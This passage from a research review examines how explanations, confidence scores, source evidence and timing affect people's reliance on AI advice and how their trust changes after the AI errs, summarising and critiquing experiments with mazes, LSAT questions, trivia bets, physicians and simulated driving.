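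*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger trial, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or, for the LSAT, a short argument adapted from a test-preparation book. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people got 89% right when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. The AI alone got 84%.

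The overall figures combine two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations made people more likely to accept any answer. For the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less.

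### Making checking cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations had failed in earlier trials because they did not make the AI's answers much easier to check. They see over-reliance as a choice and not as an unavoidable bias. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it, or do the task alone, and weighs the effort of each option against the value of being right. Accepting takes almost no effort. Checking is worthwhile compared with accepting if:

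(accuracy after checking − accuracy of the AI) × value of a right answer > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, people who check are right 95% of the time, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking then earns an extra 7.5 cents on average, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would do the work for less than that. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking adds 0.15 cents and few people would bother. People also have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If it is right 94% of the time, checking adds only half a cent even when a right answer earns 50 cents.

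An explanation can change the outcome by making the AI's answer easier to check. It makes little difference if people can easily see the answer themselves, or if following the explanation takes as long as doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

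In the smallest mazes, 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. It made no clear difference in the 25-by-25 mazes either. In the 50-by-50 mazes, the path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate overall. If the estimated effect is in log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path (95% credible interval 2.4 to 16).

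The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right..."). These contained the same information, but participants had to trace every turn themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Designers could seldom offer such a clear warning, because a system that could detect that its path crossed a wall could have chosen another route.

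The last two studies tested the other parts of the account. In the first, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when each right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the second, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with the suggestion and an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

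These studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. A path gives people everything they need to check its exit, and every wrong path had a visible flaw. A heat map or a list of feature weights shows what influenced an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this and say they deliberately used perfect explanations. They set out to measure over-reliance, not how often people rejected right suggestions. However, four out of five suggestions were right, so accuracy in the large mazes could hardly have risen if the paths had made people reject many of the right ones.

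The account fits Bansal and colleagues' results, but only in hindsight. The reviews may have been easy enough to judge without help, and reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a more ordinary task to test explanations that people could check. A concept bottleneck model first detects which of several readable features are present, then bases its prediction on those features alone. The list of features is therefore a faithful explanation, although the model may have detected some of them wrongly. In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model's explanations covered six features that people could look for in the email, such as time pressure and a request to reply.

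When the model was wrong, people who saw the features classified 68% of emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). Overall accuracy was 83% with the features and 81% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant saw only two wrong answers, so the benefit is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. In a further study, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, and some of them could correct a feature and see whether the prediction changed. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that this kind of explanation improves accuracy only when the task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify, and people actively try out changes.

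### Written explanations for puzzles and legal reasoning

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the same kind of support can have quite different effects on different tasks. In their first experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

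Two further experiments, one with visual puzzles and the other with LSAT questions, tested each form of support on a separate group of 20 students. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The table gives the main results. The probabilities are the AI's estimates of how likely each possible answer was to be correct.

| Task | Support added to the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Answered correctly despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
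|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's mistakes more than twice as often as students who saw written explanations. But recovery rates did not differ significantly across the forms of support (p = 0.055), and overall accuracy hardly differed. The revised version of the paper no longer presents the result as a general paradox about explanations. The comparison is also flawed because the explanations and the probabilities came from different AI systems, whose wrong answers may not have been equally tempting.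 The probabilities also covered every option, so a student who doubted the AI's first choice could pick its second.

On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations improved both kinds of decision, and students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, but the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one set may be an error. Students did much better with the AI-written explanations than with the expert-written ones, which came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier trial. Explanations may therefore have failed in that trial because of how they were written rather than because of the task.

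Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. Checking would then take less effort on the LSAT. The two experiments also differed in the AI systems and in the quality of the explanations and probabilities, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

### Explanations that mainly increase acceptance

In the used-car trial reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, using AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could have been due to chance. If both estimates are accurate, the explanations improve decisions whenever the AI is right in more than about a third of cases. But no group judged more than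 67% of the prices correctly, so every group would have done better by accepting all the advice.

The same trial tested another way of showing the AI's reasoning. Some people saw separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications beside the combined verdict. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. At those rates, the extra detail helps only if the AI is right in more than about 55% of cases. People became more willing to follow the verdict when the two assessments agreed, although the verdict was no more likely to be right in those cases. They did not become more cautious when the assessments disagreed.

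*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in accuracy from explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. The persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable, which could matter when time is short.

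*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux et al., 2025) reports similar effects from a field experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. One group worked alone, one saw AI recommendations, and one saw recommendations with written rationales. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. They agreed more when the rationales were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

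The 19% figure describes evaluators with AI in general, so it does not isolate the effect of the rationales. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, provides more direct evidence. It reports that the rationales influenced subjective judgements, which evaluators would find hardest to check, at every level of expertise.

According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report, the AI persuaded evaluators to go against an expert panel's decisions and pass over promising innovations. The report warns that advice with explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Both groups with AI still outperformed the group without it, so any harm is only in comparison with recommendations alone. The experts' decisions are also an uncertain standard, since nobody yet knew which of these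 early-stage ideas would succeed.

### Formats that make errors easier to find

If explanations help by making answers easier to check, their format should matter. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting solutions written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, factual reasoning and logic. The researchers inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors and said which format they preferred. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct solution.

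| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Located the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

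The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for locating errors. Participants did best with plain step-by-step reasoning, which they also rated the easiest to understand and the most reliable for making decisions. They also located most errors in solutions divided into smaller problems, so more structure was not always a disadvantage. But that format led to the most false alarms, which in real use could make people reject correct answers.

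The differences in false alarms are weak evidence. Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, and only some of those solutions were correct, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably the difference between 2 false alarms and 5. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. Participants were asked to judge solutions, not to decide whether to act on advice, so the study shows which formats make checking easier but not whether people would check without being asked.

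### Confidence scores

People can use a confidence score to decide which cases to check more closely, if the system is right less often when it reports low confidence, but the score doesn't help them examine the AI's reasoning. On the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected wrong advice more often than those shown written explanations, but followed right advice less often. On the LSAT, the same was true of students shown probabilities compared with students who saw only the AI's answer. Overall accuracy was slightly lower, and none of these differences is large for groups of 20.

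The result on the LSAT may have been poor partly because the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Badly calibrated scores like these can draw people's attention away from the mistakes.

Good confidence scores may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues' participants relied on the AI more when it was more confident, as they should have, but their decisions became no more accurate. Working alone, they were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%, and the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. Doubting the AI's answer did not help when their own was no better. When the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so the scores could do little to improve their answers.

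Bansal and colleagues tested a system that presented arguments for the AI's two most likely answers, instead of only one, when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the second argument may have made them realize that the AI could be wrong without helping them find the right answer.

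Confidence scores take users little effort to understand. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, students gave probabilities an average clarity rating of 4.42 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for written explanations and 3.43 for heat maps. A more serious drawback arises if designers use confidence to take some decisions away from people, because nobody could then correct a mistake that the AI made with high confidence. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had imposed its answer whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so it may not hold for new ones.

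### Source evidence

Another option is to show people the material behind the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can generate as much energy as it takes to build. Half of the verdicts were right. For each verdict, participants could open two evidence documents and had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no real explanation, one saw an explanation of the verdict, and one saw why the system was more or less certain.

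| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the system's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups relied on correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect either rate. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. However, those who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. Some may have treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence, although they did not rely on significantly more wrong verdicts.

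The trial can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had access to it. Participants could also reject a verdict by asking for more research, without deciding on the right answer. That probably made caution easier than it was in the trials with puzzles or apartments.

An earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues review varied access to sources. When a language model's answers listed sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers. Yet they opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen sources with correct information, so the links may have worked partly by making right answers look more credible than wrong ones. That benefit could disappear if a system cited respectable sources for a false claim.

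Placing the documents inside the task encouraged far more checking. Almost two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The main drawback is the time this takes, and participants had up to five minutes for each claim. Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

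### Asking for the person's answer first

A system can also make people think before they accept its advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They found that these reduced over-reliance significantly compared with showing explanations alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the same measures made people follow correct advice less often. On their account, cognitive forcing increases the effort needed to accept the AI's answer but does not make mistakes easier to find.

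In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, a thousand people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they learned that a model would help them, and then revised their estimates. Those who saw the model's formula were better at correcting its mistakes than similar groups in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual layouts before the formula could distract them. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula gave the model's predictions about as much weight as people who didn't.

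Cognitive forcing takes extra effort, and people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction could end up with one that produces more errors. The benefit of cognitive forcing went mostly to people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' large mazes, where the highlighted path made checking easier, the benefit did not detectably depend on this trait.

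## Experiments on how trust changes after errors

The trials above mostly averaged people's decisions over a single session. Someone who uses a system repeatedly also learns from its record, and many researchers think this learning is lopsided, with trust slow to build and quick to collapse. Yet people also go on following systems that are often wrong. The idea that over-trust and distrust are asymmetrical combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

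- A visible error lowers trust more than a success raises it.
- Distrust spreads from one part of a system to another, for example from its explanations to its advice.
- Over-trust persists because people do not see the errors that would correct it.

Few of the relevant experiments use explanations. Most use advice alone or advice with a confidence score. A confidence score can mislead people by making a wrong answer look reliable or a right one look doubtful.

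### Errors compared with successes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the classic evidence that people judge machines harshly. In five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. They first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether the model or the person would determine their bonus. The person's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students, and almost twice as much error for the states. But in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In three of the four, this also held for those who had seen it outperform the person.

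These studies compare the effect of seeing a machine's errors with the effect of seeing a person's, rather than with the effect of seeing successes. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one. Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In the largest study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen them expected 15. Its actual rate was about 6 in 50. Those who had seen the forecasts used the model less than they should have, even though they still overestimated how often it would be exactly right.

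*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) compared how an automated aid's errors and successes changed people's trust in it. Seventy-five people studied a set of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they chose, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

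| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Every kind of error moved trust further than any kind of success. Advice that led participants to correct a wrong answer raised trust by 1.9, while advice that led them to abandon a right one lowered it by 5.0. This is the fairest comparison because both kinds of advice changed the result of one trial. Trust fell slightly less when participants ignored bad advice and answered correctly, so they partly judged the aid by their own performance.

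Yang and colleagues conclude that errors affect trust more strongly than successes do. But someone with no bias against errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose a person's trust is a running estimate of the aid's accuracy, currently 80%. A success is 20 points better than expected and an error is 80 points worse, so an error should move the estimate four times as far. For someone who expects 72%, the ratio is about 2.6, the same as the ratio of 5.0 to 1.9. This explanation also predicts that errors should lower trust more when the aid is usually right. The aid's reliability made no significant difference to the changes in trust, which counts against the explanation, though 75 people in three groups is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

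People can react more strongly to each error than to each success and still trust a good system, because its successes far outnumber its errors. If trust rises about 1.5 points after a success and falls about 4.3 after an error, it would hold steady with an aid that is right roughly three times in four. By the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a similar result with simulated people. The model gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success, but total gains in trust still exceeded total losses at every level of reliability tested.

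People may also lose more trust after an error because their trust was higher beforehand. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that delivered materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The fall was nearly twice as large as the rise, but it also started from a higher level. An apology with a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, about where it had started.

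### How long the damage lasts

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured trust by how much people would bet. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned the result. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was informative, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones.

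After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers in which the AI's confidence was at least 70%, and another saw five right answers in which its confidence was at most 40%. The remaining 45 questions were normal. The group that had seen confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average and made the right judgement 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group. Hesitantly right answers reduced bets much less, but the two kinds of misleading answers differed less in their effect on earnings. After the five misleading answers, people earned about 4.0 cents per question in the confidently wrong group and 4.2 cents in the hesitantly right group, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

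In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Earnings per question afterwards | Average bet, last 20 questions | Right judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
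| 9 | 2.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

The figures are uneven, since people who saw three such answers earned slightly more than people who saw one. But the damage could outlast the answers that caused it. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet 1.5 cents less on their judgements. A right bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so someone who was right 90% of the time would have earned most by betting the full 10 cents.

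The comparison between the two kinds of misleading confidence is unusually even, with five answers of each kind, equal stakes and instant feedback. However, the two groups differed in more than the confidence scores, because one saw five wrong answers in a row and the other five right ones. A group that saw five wrong answers with low confidence would have shown how much of the lost trust was due to the errors themselves. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because people could bet heavily that it was wrong.

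### Whether distrust spreads

Dhuliawala and colleagues also mixed trivia and maths questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the damage carried over. (In a driving simulation, Kaufman and colleagues found a similar spread from a car's explanations to its driving.)

Few experiments test whether distrust spreads further than trust. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This link applied to high estimates as well as low ones,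 so people may over-trust an AI system as a travel planner because it checks grammar well. Some of the link may also reflect stable differences between people, because an optimist would give high estimates on every task.

Distrust can also spread between systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a study of moral judgements, people who saw one AI system act badly thought worse of AI systems in general, and this effect was stronger than the equivalent effect for humans. The paper suggests that people may see AI systems as all alike and so treat one system's bad act as evidence about the rest.

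In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined whether distrust of a system's confidence scores spreads to its answers. In two experiments, each with 126 people, participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, participants had no help in judging the scores, and only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. Participants too often followed wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected right advice from the underconfident one.

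In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also revealed the right answers during ten practice photographs and then gave the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. With the overconfident AI, the rate of over-reliance was 10 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, but the rate of under-reliance was 7 points higher. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the overconfident AI's advice raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment. Advice from the well-calibrated AI raised accuracy by about 12 points in both experiments.

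Participants who learned that the confidence scores were miscalibrated also lost trust in the AI's predictions. Some of that loss is reasonable for the overconfident AI, since people who had believed its scores would have expected it to be right 80% of the time. The results for the underconfident AI are better evidence that distrust of the scores spread to the predictions. Its users learned that it was right more often than its scores suggested, which should have raised their trust in its predictions, but their trust fell too. Seeing errors can't by itself explain the fall, because people with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback and their trust barely changed. The effect on behaviour was less consistent. People with the underconfident AI already rejected right advice often, and the help didn't significantly change how often they did so.

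Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so differences between the samples could have contributed to the result. It still suggests that warning users about misleading explanations carries a risk, because users who learn that a system's explanations are unfaithful may also discount its advice, even if the advice is as accurate as before.

### Physicians who did not learn from patients' outcomes

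Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found the opposite problem. In two experiments, 223 physicians (105 in one and 118 in the other) treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both halves. For each patient, physicians decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

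| | First experiment: "high" / "low" | Second experiment: "high" / "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

In both experiments, physicians came to believe that the drug worked better for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Physicians rated the reliability of the AI's labels only in the first experiment, giving an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint.

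The physicians' choices helped to hide the error in the first experiment. Because they gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, about 65% of those patients would have recovered on average, compared with about 48% of the "low" ones. Anyone who compared these overall rates would have thought the AI was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare "high" and "low" patients who had received the same treatment. On average only about 3 of the 30 "high" patients went untreated, which left few untreated patients to compare. In the second experiment the two groups recovered equally often, but the false labels still influenced the physicians.

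Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no indication that the AI was experimental, and are trained to follow established classifications. The results also don't show that the physicians followed the labels because they trusted AI. An earlier study by the same team found similar behaviour among internet users whose labels were not described as coming from an AI system. In the physicians' experiment, those who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

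### How the visibility of errors could reconcile the findings

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants could see immediately when an answer was wrong. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment saw every outcome, but no single outcome showed that a label was wrong, because some highly sensitive patients would fail to recover even if the labels were accurate. People may therefore lose trust quickly when they can identify an error but keep it when they can't. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly predicted that people would be much more willing to use algorithms when they couldn't see the errors.

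Jones and colleagues tested this by varying whether students learned the right answers. An AI adviser was right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them, and then argued against the student's answer to a fifth. In the first two experiments, the student had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question. In the third, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question after a conversation with it.

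| Student's confidence on the fifth question | AI's record | Right answers revealed | Right answers not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Low | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| High | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| High | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students did not learn the right answers, the AI's record made no significant difference. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken somewhat more often than the always-right one, but they followed it just as much.

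Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls only when people see errors. In the low-confidence rows, revealing the answers lowered reliance on the always-wrong AI by 28 percentage points and raised reliance on the always-right one by only 5. This fits their conclusion, but reliance was already about 90% without feedback, so it could hardly rise. In the high-confidence rows, where reliance had room to rise, revealing four successes raised it by 29 points and revealing four errors lowered it by 27. These figures are rough because each group had only about 40 to 60 people, but they suggest that errors and successes can have similar effects when people see equal numbers of both.

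The experiments also show that over-trust can come from seeing an AI succeed, as well as from not seeing its errors. In the third experiment, the students who had seen the AI succeed four times were the most likely to give up a right answer. Seeing errors does not always prevent over-reliance. After four exposed errors, the AI still persuaded 61% of students on questions where they had little confidence. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their estimates of an AI system's accuracy only about half as much as the evidence justified. At that rate, someone who starts with too much trust could continue to over-trust the system for a long time, even if they saw every error.

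Explanations can make errors easier or harder to see. The highlighted path that ran through a wall in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes exposed a wrong answer, and so did some of the mismatched bird photographs. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer makes the error harder to see. If changes in trust depend on whether people notice errors, a plausible but misleading explanation could lead people to accept a wrong answer and also hide the evidence that should have lowered their trust in the system.

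How people act on the advice also affects which errors they see. A traveller who believes a false "genuine" label may arrive at a bad hotel, blame the tool and trust it less. One who believes a false "fake" label books elsewhere and never learns that the first hotel was good, so has no reason to trust the tool less.

### What a fair test of asymmetry needs

An experiment that compared the two errors fairly would need them to be equally common, equally serious and equally easy to notice. To make them equally common, the AI system would have to be right half the time when it disagrees with the participant, so that there are as many chances to follow wrong advice as to reject right advice. This also removes the problem in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because someone who expects the AI to be right half the time has no reason to find its errors more surprising than its successes. Trust should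 start near the middle of its range, with as much room to rise as to fall.

The stakes are equal when a participant loses as much by following wrong advice as by rejecting right advice. Dhuliawala and colleagues came close to this with symmetrical bets. They note that real stakes often differ, as when a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. If people react more strongly to the missed tumour, they may be responding to the harm rather than to the AI's error itself.

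To make good and bad advice equally visible, participants would have to learn the right answer after every decision, even when they rejected the advice. A second group should never learn the answer, as in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, to provide a baseline for both gains and losses in trust. To test whether distrust spreads further than trust, researchers could make one function of the system unexpectedly bad for some people and unexpectedly good for others, then measure how much each group relies on a different function.

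Such a test would measure changes in trust, not how often people make each of the two errors, rejecting right advice and following wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and tests whether one error is more common than the other. People could reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice even if their trust rose and fell at the same rate, for example because they started with too little trust.

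## Experiments on simulated driving and other timed tasks

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people had at least a minute to study an explanation, and often as long as they liked. When a car suddenly alerts its driver that it needs help, the driver has only seconds to read or hear the explanation, compare it with the road, decide what to do and act.

### How a deadline changes the use of an explanation

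Suppose a car is driving itself at 65 mph (29 metres a second) towards a stopped lorry. It signals the driver to take over when the lorry is 203 metres away, seven seconds before impact. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, gave drivers the same seven seconds. Assume that the driver reads four words a second, needs 1.5 seconds to look up and find the hazard, and needs another second to decide and press the brake. Assume also that the car holds its speed until the driver brakes and then needs 53 metres to stop.

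| | No explanation | Two words | Twelve words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 0 s | 0.5 s | 3 s |
| Total time before braking | 2.5 s | 3 s | 5.5 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 73 m | 87 m | 160 m |
| Distance left for stopping | 131 m | 116 m | 44 m |

At 65 mph, a driver who reads all twelve words of the message brakes too late and hits the lorry at about 27 mph. At 30 mph, the same driver could read them all and stop about 9 metres short of it. The times are rough assumptions, but at 65 mph the driver travels another 29 metres for each second of delay before braking, whatever the reason.

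A good explanation can also save time. If the two words tell the driver where to look, and so shorten the search by more than half a second, the driver brakes sooner than with no explanation. A wrong explanation can delay braking. If the message reads "Cyclist right" when the hazard is the lorry ahead, it will be too late to stop once the driver has spent about 2.2 seconds looking for the cyclist. In an untimed experiment, the same mistake would only puzzle a participant for a moment.

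Deadlines also affect whether people check advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people check an AI system's answer when the expected gain is worth the effort. But a driver who is willing to check may not have time to do so before having to act. Someone who saw the advice first may then accept it, while someone who had already made up their mind may stick to their own answer. Time pressure could therefore increase either over-reliance or under-reliance.

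### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, one that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that pointed to the medicine.

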